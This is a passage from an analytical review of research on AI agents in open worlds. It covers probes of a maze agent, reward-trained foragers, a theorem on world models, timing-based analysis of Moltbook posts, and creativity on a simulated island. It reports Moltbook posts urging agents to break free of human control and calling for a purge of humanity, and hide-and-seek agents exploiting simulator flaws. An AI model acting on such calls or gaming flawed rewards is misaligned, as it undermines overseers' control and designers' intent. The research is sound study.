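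On 11 by 11 grids, the more complex probe had its best result, 75.7 per cent, while a simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent. The model may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a more complex probe can also construct more of the map itself, which makes it less clear how much of the map was in the model. Running the more complex probe on a model with random weights would help to show how much the probe constructs.

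To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, because a decoder that predicted one move at a time could have used its own earlier guesses to produce a plausible route. The table shows how the readings changed after the model reasoned.

| Information read from the activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
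| Distance to the goal | 3.16 steps off on average | 2.67 steps off on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and the map harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. The model could still consult the map, because the grid remained in its context. The probe also misses some of what the model has worked out. By the end of its reasoning the model has usually settled on a move, but the probe still got a third of these moves wrong.

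The evidence for longer plans is weaker than it looks, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. Before the agent reasoned, the decoder predicted its next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But a simpler decoder could predict only the first move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and then repeat it four times. If the agent repeated its previous move 65 per cent of the time (an invented figure), this decoder would get all five right in $0.415\times0.65^4$ of cases, or about 7.4 per cent. To show that the activations contain a plan, the original decoder would have to beat this kind of guess, especially on routes with turns.

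### Whether the agent uses the map

A model can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, a probe trained on a street camera's pictures could read the time of day from the shadows, even if the camera's software only counted cars. Even a perfectly reliable probe therefore would not show whether the model used the information the probe found. This problem is separate from Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that one goal may take different forms inside different systems.

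Arghal and colleagues first looked for indirect evidence. They treated the decoded map as the agent's belief about the grid and worked out the best moves on it. Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. An agent that seems to blunder may therefore be pursuing its goal sensibly, but with an inaccurate map.

But the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, at 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent on average. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to choose a single cell even when a position is blurred. When they allowed several candidate positions, the fit rose above that for the real grid, but adding candidates also makes more moves count as correct. A better comparison would use maps with the same amount of random blurring,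 to test whether the errors in the decoded map come from the agent.

They also tried a direct test called activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They used two grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. If the copied activations contain the map that guides the agent, the agent should choose a best move for the grid they came from.

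Copying from a single layer of the model never changed the move in 456 attempts, which included the layers and markers from which the probes had decoded the map. Copying from all layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid's symbols or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result provides little evidence about how the model navigates.

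Despite the failed attempts, the model may still use the decoded map. It may hold the same information in several layers, in which case changing one copy would have no effect, just as deleting one of two sufficient prompts would not stop an agent from building a tower. Arghal and colleagues call these interventions preliminary and leave open whether the map affects the agent's behaviour. They also mention research on a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which found a representation of the board that causally affects the model's output. Nobody has yet shown this for the maze agent. The edits to the island agents' notes are stronger evidence of causation, because removing one sentence removed a particular ability.

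The maze agent could see the whole grid, so the experiment doesn't cover exploration. In early trials with hidden cells, agents running on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking returned to areas they had already explored and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left exploration for later work. Those models are much weaker than the ones that later did well on ARC-AGI-3.

### Foragers trained by reward

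*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a survival game built on Craftax in which exploration and memory are central. An agent lives in an arena of 96 by 96 cells but sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It must find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep. Each patch of cows runs out and recovers slowly, so the agent has to leave it and come back later. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena.

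The agents were small neural networks trained from scratch, with no text to recall. At each step, an agent received the reward

$$R=0.1\,\big(1+\operatorname{sign}(h-5)+\operatorname{sign}(f-5)+\operatorname{sign}(d-5)+\operatorname{sign}(e-5)\big)$$

where $h$, $f$, $d$ and $e$ are its levels of health, food, drink and energy. The sign is 1 if a level is above 5, which is half the maximum, and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four levels above half receives 0.5 per step, and one that is short of food receives 0.3. The formula contains no reward for exploring or planning, and the agents had no component that simulates the world in order to compare courses of action.

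The trained agents nevertheless explored in an orderly way. They looped out from the starting point, each time in a new direction, until they had covered most of the arena. Then they travelled more directly between patches they had already found. Statistical analysis showed that they favoured patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and patches they had visited recently. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with one that had no such memory, performance fell sharply. This is good causal evidence that successful foraging depended on memory.

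Planning is harder to establish. An agent that moves towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple heuristic, as Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write in their plain-language account. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from neuroscience, where experimenters read an animal's position from the activity of its brain cells. They trained a linear decoder to estimate the agent's position at other times from the network's 512 internal values. It did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

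An agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan, just as a ball's landing point can be predicted from its position and speed. A forager that usually continues in its current direction, or regularly returns to its starting point, would also be predictable from its present state. The researchers compared the decoder with a baseline based on average movement. A harder test would compare the decoder with a forecast that uses the agent's current position, direction and usual habits. An experimenter could also block the route halfway and see whether the decoded future position changes before the agent turns.

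The designers had also trained the agents to track their positions, using an additional objective that required the network to predict its current position relative to the starting point. Without this objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and performance fell in large arenas. The decoded positions therefore didn't arise from the survival reward alone, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe planning-like behaviour as emerging purely from the network's dynamics. They are right that no objective required the network to predict future positions, but predicting the next few steps depends mostly on knowing the current position accurately, which the designers had trained the network to do.

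The added objective may also have shaped the exploratory loops. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that agents return to the start to reorient themselves, and the objective measures their position from that same point. Comparing the loops of agents trained with and without the objective would show how much of this behaviour comes from the pressure to survive.

### When competence implies a model

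Both sets of researchers needed access to a model's internal activations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's choices are enough under certain conditions. If an agent can achieve a wide range of many-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. They define this predictive model as the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

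The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. In an invented example, pulling a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter tells the agent that it will succeed in either of these cases:

- it steps left first, and the gate then opens on at most six of the next ten pulls
- it steps right first, and the gate then opens on more than six of them

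The agent can't influence the gate, so its best choice is to step towards the more likely outcome. "More than six" has a probability of 65 per cent, so a competent agent steps right. If the experimenter changes the number from six to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 62 per cent, and the agent should step left. The point at which it switches shows that the agent acts as if the gate opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every action and state recovers the whole model.

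Richens and colleagues also proved how accurate the recovered model $\hat P$ must be:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals, 0.07 if it can handle 101, and 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have better models, even if they sometimes fail.

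Richens and colleagues proved that a short-sighted agent can be perfect at goals decided by its next step even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. Inferring that an agent has a model therefore depends on its competence across long sequences of goals.

It also depends on assumptions about the world and the agent, which the table compares with conditions in open worlds.

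| Assumption in the original theorem | How it can fail in an open world |
|---|---|
| The world has a finite number of states and fixed rules | Other agents learn and start to behave differently |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | The agent uses up something that the world never replaces |
| The agent observes the whole state | A Minecraft player sees only its surroundings |
| The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances | Language models usually select their output partly at random |
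| The agent's failure rate stays within a limit for all the required goals | The agent builds well but can't find its way home |

The last assumption may be less strict in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average. Because that world was tiny, the result only modestly supports applying the method to Minecraft.

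In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. The agent's failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two ways of succeeding does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information about the gate. The extension also gives the agent unlimited time, so that it can reach any state by wandering at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less, as it would for most real agents.

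The theorem also covers Block's machine, because it makes no assumption about how the agent works inside. A giant table that chose well for every such goal would also contain the gate's probability, since an experimenter could work it out from the entries. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Probes, by contrast, may find knowledge even in an agent that plans too poorly to act competently.

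The theorem also does not fully establish understanding as defined above, because it covers new goals only in a world whose rules stay the same. If the rules change, an agent could keep relying on a model that is no longer accurate. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They argue that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

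GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't prove that it had a general model of any game. The theorem requires competence at many goals in the same world, and each level has only one winning condition. The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict the patrols in tu93 are more direct evidence, because ARC Prize could see the predictions.

The either-or goals could also be a practical test of understanding. An experimenter would let an agent watch the gate, offer it the two ways of succeeding, and note where it switches from right to left. The experimenter would then change the gate to open on only 30 per cent of pulls, let the agent watch another fifty pulls, and offer the goals again. An agent that correctly predicts how the changed gate behaves should now switch at about three. It should also do well at new goals that depend on the gate, such as deciding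 whether to wait for it to open or take the long way round.

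## Telling autonomous posts from human-prompted ones on Moltbook

Readers of Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, could see only the agents' posts, whereas an experimenter who controls an agent's input knows every message it has received. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the forum in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote, while people may watch. Once an owner connects an agent, usually one built on the OpenClaw framework, it can take part without further instructions.

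Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, calling for a purge of humanity and proposing a language that only agents would understand. One announced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained* reproduces an X post in which the agent's owner claimed that it had built the religion while he slept and that he had woken up to 43 prophets. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported that the agents did all this "without human intervention".

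Nobody could tell from a Moltbook post alone whether it was autonomous or human-prompted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million registered agents. A flaw in the site also let people post directly under an agent's name. A post about consciousness could therefore come from an agent on its own schedule, from an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or from a person typing.

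### Timing as evidence

OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to check the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook instructs agents to wait at least four hours between visits, but an owner can interrupt this schedule at any time by telling the agent to post. Li reasoned that agents should post at regular intervals if left to their timers, but irregularly if people often prompt them.

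The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

In an invented example, one agent's gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another's are 0.5, 1, 14, 0.5 and 4 hours. Both average 4 hours. The standard deviation is 0.63 hours for the first agent and 5.17 for the second, so their coefficients of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) are 0.16 and 1.29. Li classes an agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1, and ambiguous if it is in between.

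The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents during Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that the measure requires. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous. The other 82 per cent of agents were not classified, so the results don't show that people were prompting most of the agents on Moltbook.

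### What else changes the rhythm

The heartbeat sets when an agent checks the forum, but not whether it posts. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ on each visit. The gaps between its posts are then multiples of four hours, with a CoV of $\sqrt{1-p}$. To be classed as autonomous, which requires a CoV below 0.5, the agent has to post on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts only when it finds a thread relevant will usually not meet this threshold, even if nobody ever prompts it.

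The table gives the CoV for six invented agents.

| Agent | CoV | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wakes every 4 hours and always posts once | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Wakes every 4 hours and posts three times in quick succession | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
| Has nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, during an outage | 1.50 | Human-influenced |
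| Posts an advertisement that its owner wrote, once an hour | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts when its owner tells it to, at nine every morning | 0 | Autonomous |

Errors are possible in both directions. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, almost twice the six posts that a four-hour cycle allows at one post per visit. Many of them were probably running on faster timers or simple scripts, and a script that posts the same text every hour is coded behaviour.

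### The outage as a test

Li had no record of which posts people had prompted. Neither promotional language in the posts nor the owners' profiles were significantly related to timing, so the main check on the method is a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and when it reopened on 3 February, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this difference as confirmation of the method, since owners who prompt their agents personally would notice the reopening first. The 36.9 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent above.

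But the outage alone could have produced this result. Any agent that posted before and after it has a very long gap in its record, and the table shows that one such gap can move an otherwise perfectly regular agent into the human-influenced class. Li filtered out gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. The agents that reappeared within six hours were probably mostly old ones with this gap, whereas tens of thousands of agents joined later and don't have it. Recalculating every CoV without the outage gap would show how much of the difference remains.

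Li also claims that timer-driven agents resumed before their owners came back because they needed no reconfiguration, which contradicts the account of the reset. The paper gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the outage. The later date fits the 44-hour duration and the 41.7-hour gap in the data from *Fast Response or Silence* (2026). Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

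### Six viral claims

Li then traced six topics that had attracted attention. For each one, Li searched by keyword for the earliest post and used its author's timing class as evidence of where the topic came from. Li also treated a sharp fall in the topic's share of posts after the outage as a sign of human effort.

| Topic | Timing of first author | Fall after the outage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
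| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six began with an agent classified as autonomous, but only four of the agents that started them had been classified. Since 15.3 per cent of classified agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time ($0.847^4=0.51$), so the result is not decisive.

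The falls in popularity aren't much better as evidence. Stories about "my human" declined almost fourfold, yet Li attributes the stories to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A topic can therefore decline sharply even if owners didn't prompt the posts. Fading novelty would also make a topic less popular, as would the surge of advertising after the restart.

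The consciousness posts may have no single origin. The search terms included words as common as "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The platform's instruction file suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life". Szeider's agents on Claude Opus 4.1 turned to similar questions with no forum to copy from. Many agents could have arrived at the subject separately because of the instruction file and their training, without an owner asking them to and without being conscious.

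Crustafarianism is a better candidate for human help. In *Moltbook*, an early field report on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that agents on the forum were much better at founding things than at continuing them, and he suspects that a person kept this religion going. Li points to the founding post's absurd humour and its "63 Prophet seats", though a language model could easily have written both. Much of the imagery came from the setting, since lobsters moult and have claws, and every agent saw the names Moltbook and OpenClaw. Two of the tenets listed in Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, that memory is sacred and that the heartbeat is a prayer, turn parts of the scaffold into doctrine. We don't know what the owner told his agent before he went to bed, whereas we know that the researchers in Project Sid planted the religion there.

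### Governance and religion by keyword

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of the same period and described the forum very differently. They reported that 27,269 agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They also found very little conversation, which they call the illusion of sociality. Only 4.1 per cent of the links between agents were reciprocal, 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and more than half of all comments were exact duplicates.

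The two papers agree on the structure of the conversations. Li found even lower reciprocity, at 1.09 per cent, but the data included only 11.6 per cent of all comments, so some mutual exchanges would have looked one-sided.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Li about the origin of the posts, partly because they define spontaneity differently. Zhang and colleagues call behaviour spontaneous if the agents had no predefined roles or hierarchy, while Li asks whether a person triggered the post. If an owner tells an agent to found a church, the agent's behaviour can still be spontaneous by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but Li would not count it as autonomous.

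The evidence for institutions is also thin. Zhang and colleagues detected them by counting keywords, and found 99,952 mentions of governance terms. The counts show that agents used political vocabulary, but not that they governed anything. A rule that agents voted on and then obeyed would be an institution, and the taxpayers in Project Sid came closer to that, even though they were prompted. Crustafarianism's own community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

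Zhang and colleagues mostly treat posts as the agents' own, although some of their findings suggest human involvement. Activity peaked during American and European business hours, which they took as indirect evidence that owners ran most agents interactively. However, a timer that stops when the owner's laptop is closed would produce the same pattern. They also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate texts or numbered names, in 13.7 per cent of agents.

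This matters most for the highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to break free of human control. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such posts and the replies to them that agents' thoughtfulness makes them easy to manipulate. But three of the top four posts came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, which Li identifies as part of a four-account bot farm that wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February. When several of the four accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The top post's score of 730,718 was about 27 times the number of agents in the data, so it can't be a count of interested agents.

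In one group of posts in Li's data, which the paper calls technical "CLAW Mint" discussions, 64 per cent of authors were classed as autonomous. But Zhang and colleagues found that 136 accounts had posted an identical command for creating CLAW tokens 2,411 times, so at least some of this discussion was probably a script that people had set up to make money.

### Who wrote the persona

Even if timing identified every post that an owner had triggered, a person could still have shaped the content of the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose persona file describes a lobster prophet can post sermons every four hours for a month without anyone prompting it. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed eleven owners of agents that ran on a regular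 schedule, and all eleven had given their agents guidance or source material.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such files on Moltbook, after Meta bought the platform in March. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, all woken by timers, and changed one part of the configuration at a time. An agent with the default persona averaged 92 words per post or comment, while one configured as a reserved oracle averaged 9 and one configured as an explainer averaged 261. An agent configured as a contrarian used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the default agent. When the researchers changed the model instead, the average length ranged only from 92 to 216 words.

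Each condition had only one agent, and the wake-up message for the persona agents included an instruction to engage according to their personality file, which may have strengthened the file's influence. Even so, with about 400 sessions, a ninefold or tenfold drop in length is hard to attribute to chance. People had largely decided how these agents would behave, even though nobody prompted them by hand.

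### The forum and the island

Researchers can observe tens of thousands of agents on Moltbook, with different owners, models and purposes, in a setting where some people stood to make money. They can also see events that no experimenter would have planned, such as the bot farm. But Li had to guess from timestamps what the owners had typed. Cloos and colleagues knew that nobody had asked for a drawing of a sailboat, and they could change an agent's persona or memory and run it again, though they had only a few dozen agents on their island.

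Wilson and colleagues controlled their own thirteen agents in an otherwise uncontrolled forum. Calculating the CoV for those agents would be a simple check on Li's method, because any agent classified as human-influenced would be a known error. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) recreates Moltbook agents in a simulation, with each agent's description and history in the system prompt, so researchers can change the model while keeping the persona.

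Astral Codex Ten proposes testing whether an agent's complaints predict its later choices. For example, an agent might post that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. The next day, the owner tells it to make money and lets it choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If the complaint reflects something that guides the agent's behaviour, the agent should tend to choose the shop. The complaint could come from the forum, and a sealed copy of the agent could then be given the choice many times. Repeating the test on a second copy, with the complaint deleted from its memory, would show whether the agent was avoiding the work or just staying consistent with its post.

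## What open worlds show about creativity

Moltbook's lobster religion and the island's cube basketball look inventive, but whether they count as creative depends on what we compare them with. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. A psychologically creative idea is new to the person who has it, while a historically creative idea is new to everyone. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles is creative only in the first sense, because people have known this for more than two thousand years. Boden also required creative ideas to be surprising and valuable, which rules out a random string of letters even if nobody has written it before.

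The first kind of novelty is hard to apply to an agent because it isn't clear what counts as the maker. An idea may be new to the agent, because it is in neither the agent's context nor its memory files, yet have appeared many times in the model's training data. Anyone who claims that an agent had a new idea therefore needs to say which earlier ideas it is being compared with, or which observer it is supposed to be new to.

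### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness as a property of what a system produces over time, whereas an open-ended environment, as defined earlier, is one that sets no final task. An observer watches the system produce one artefact after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error on artefact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The output is novel if

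$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets two conditions. First, there is always a less predictable artefact still to come. Second, seeing more of the history always makes a given later artefact easier to predict. This table uses invented prediction errors to illustrate a system that meets both.

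| Artefacts seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 8th | Error on the 12th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 11 | – | – | 2 |

The errors increase along each row and decrease down each column. The noisy television described earlier fails the first condition, because once the observer knows the range of random values, every picture is equally unpredictable and the errors stay the same along each row. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, the errors stay the same down each column, because seeing earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

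Whether a system's output counts as new and instructive depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example of a system that designs aircraft, a mouse can't learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new. The judgement also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained on a very wide range of simulated tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

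Hughes and colleagues conclude that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended for an observer who could model their training data, because a fixed body of data eventually stops surprising such an observer. They add that this reasoning fails when a model receives new context. An agent in an unfamiliar world receives new context at every step, so their argument doesn't show whether such an agent is open-ended.

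### A throw in mid-jump

The island is an unusually good case because Cloos and colleagues could compare an agent's reasoning with the simulator's code. In its sixth hour, agent 1 jumped, waited 0.2 seconds and threw a block straight up. It reached a height of 32.24, about six units more than the agent had predicted. The agent measured how high its body and a held block rose during a jump, but this didn't explain the extra height. It then proposed that the block had picked up some of its body's velocity, and predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not rise as high.

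If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, a throw on the way down should still have peaked higher than a throw from the ground, but it peaked lower. The table includes more throws from the next hour.

| Moment of the throw | Highest point of the block |
|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 19.55 |
| 0.10 seconds after the jump | 43.95 |
| 0.20 seconds after | 32.24, and 30.19 on a later try |
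| 0.25 seconds after | 24.39 |
| 0.35 seconds after, while falling | 16.27 |

The simulator computes the velocity of a thrown object as

$$\vec v_{\text{object}}=s\,\hat d+6\,\hat y+0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ is the direction of the throw and $\hat y$ points upwards. A full-strength upward throw from the ground therefore starts at a speed of 16. If the body is rising at 10, the block starts at 19.5, and if the body is falling at 10, it starts at 12.5. Because the height gained grows with the square of the speed, the block rises 49 per cent further from its release point in the first case and 39 per cent less far in the second.

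Agent 1 found the principle but not the coefficient of 0.35. It expected a throw from a raised platform to peak at about 54, but the block reached 62. It also called a delay of 0.10 seconds optimal, although it had tried nothing shorter.

The designers never asked for this rule. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, added the last term of the equation when it wrote the code from their description of the island. There are therefore several answers to the question of whether the throw was new.

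| Comparison class | Was the mid-jump throw new? |
|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Yes, because the files began as templates with no facts about the island |
| The other island agents | No, because agents 2 and 13 had found it by the fifth hour of their runs |
| The model's training text | The fact about this island was new, but the physical principle was not |
| The designers | Yes |
| The model that wrote the simulator | No, because it had put the rule there |
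| Human history | No, because physicists have understood the principle since the seventeenth century |

If the agent counts as the maker, the throw was creative in Boden's psychological sense. It was also valuable, because it achieved one of the goals the researchers later assigned. "Discovery" describes it better than "invention" because the agent found an existing rule, although it devised the sequence of jumping, waiting and throwing itself.

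The designers' surprise is weaker evidence of creativity than it seems. They had deliberately hidden the trick of making cubes with the rock and knew nothing about the throw, but an agent had to do the same kind of work to find either. The surprise is useful mainly because the designers are unlikely to have planted a hint about something they didn't know.

An agent may still have recalled the hypothesis. Many games add a player's velocity to whatever the player throws, which could be why Codex wrote the rule and why an agent thought of it. But the agent couldn't have known from recall that the rule held on this island, so it had to test the idea. Six of the thirteen agents on Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right explanation and ran a test that separated the effect of the player's velocity from that of a higher release. A seventh recorded the technique but didn't do both.

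None of the thirteen agents on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models made the discovery, but their runs lasted only ten hours, and only three of the thirteen Opus agents had made it by then. A difference this large would arise by chance about 22 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the larger model is more inventive.

In another case from the island, an agent wrongly concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its stable, non-tumbling shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. That might be true of a real flying ring, but the island has no air, and the ring's apparent advantage came from comparing unlike throws. A familiar idea probably suggested both this explanation and agent 1's, but agent 1 made a prediction that could have failed, whereas the comparison of throws couldn't have tested the idea about the ring.

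### Familiar forms in new materials

Most of what the agents made has an obvious human precedent. Agent 9 spent its later hours laying out a sundial, a triskelion and a hexagram, and then the constellations Orion, Cassiopeia and the Southern Cross. Its sports were basketball and bowling. The agents' work fits what Boden calls combinational creativity, the unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. An agent could think of a form such as Orion without exploring the island, and its contribution was to adapt that form to twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

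A few activities depended more on the island itself. Agent 9 wanted to stand inside the ring, but the command to place the ring around itself failed because its body was in the way. It put the ring at the spot where players reappear after a fall, walked off the edge of the island and reappeared inside it. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at 16:00, stood at the four as the hour hand. Agent 9's solution is the best evidence of invention among these, because it used a fact about the island to solve a problem it had met there.

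In Hughes and colleagues' sense, a series of drawings is open-ended only if it becomes less predictable as it goes on, so variety alone isn't enough. Agent 12's 25 drawings were all different, but an observer who had seen the early ones would probably expect another common symbol, and would find the sailboat no harder to predict than the anchor. The series would have become less predictable if, for example, later drawings had used a visual language that the agent had built up in earlier ones.

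### Surprises without language

Agents had surprised their designers long before researchers put language models in virtual worlds. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching objects or exploring.

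After about 25 million games of hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them in place. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because agents could apply a force to themselves without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that held it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

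OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment allowed some of these strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chases and the forts but not the "box surfing". Packt Hub lists further exploits. In one, seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

These agents had read nothing, so they can't have recalled box surfing from a story. They also didn't need to form a hypothesis about the physics. Training made any behaviour that led to more reward a little more likely, and over millions of games this was enough to find flaws that the designers had missed. An agent can therefore surprise its designers without being curious or even making a prediction. Agent 1's forecast about throwing while falling is the better evidence from the island. Agent 1 also needed only a few throws, but it could draw on everything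 the model had read about moving bodies, which makes the origin of the idea harder to trace.

The case also complicates Boden's requirement of value. Box surfing was valuable to the seekers because it won games, but Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. They expect no strategies in this arena beyond the six stages they saw, so the arena's novelty for human observers is limited, as AdA's was.

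### How people and models choose goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* compares models with ordinary people who had the same freedom to choose goals, whereas the earlier comparisons were with designers or with history. In an alchemy game, a player picks one of six potions as a goal and then tries to brew it by selecting two or four ingredients in the right order. The recipes are fixed but unknown to the player, and some potions are ingredients of others. After a short practice, players have 144 trials in which they choose their own goals, followed by a test on every potion. The 175 human players didn't know about the test and received no extra pay or credit for learning recipes.

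The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur fifty times each. Centaur is a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. They measured how widely each player spread its choices by their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of trials in which the player chose potion $i$. Equal choices give the maximum, $\ln 6$ or 1.79. People averaged 1.67, which is as varied as choosing equally among 5.3 potions. An invented player that picks one potion 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent scores 0.49, the equivalent of 1.6 potions.

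Most models spread their choices less than people did. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen favoured the easier two-ingredient potions, and most models tended to repeat their previous goal. GPT-5 and Qwen brewed more potions successfully than people during the free trials, but their scores dropped in the test because they had kept making potions they already mastered. Claude did poorly throughout. Gemini came closest to people. It learned nearly every recipe and, like many people, rotated through the potions in a regular cycle, but its choices were still less varied than theirs.

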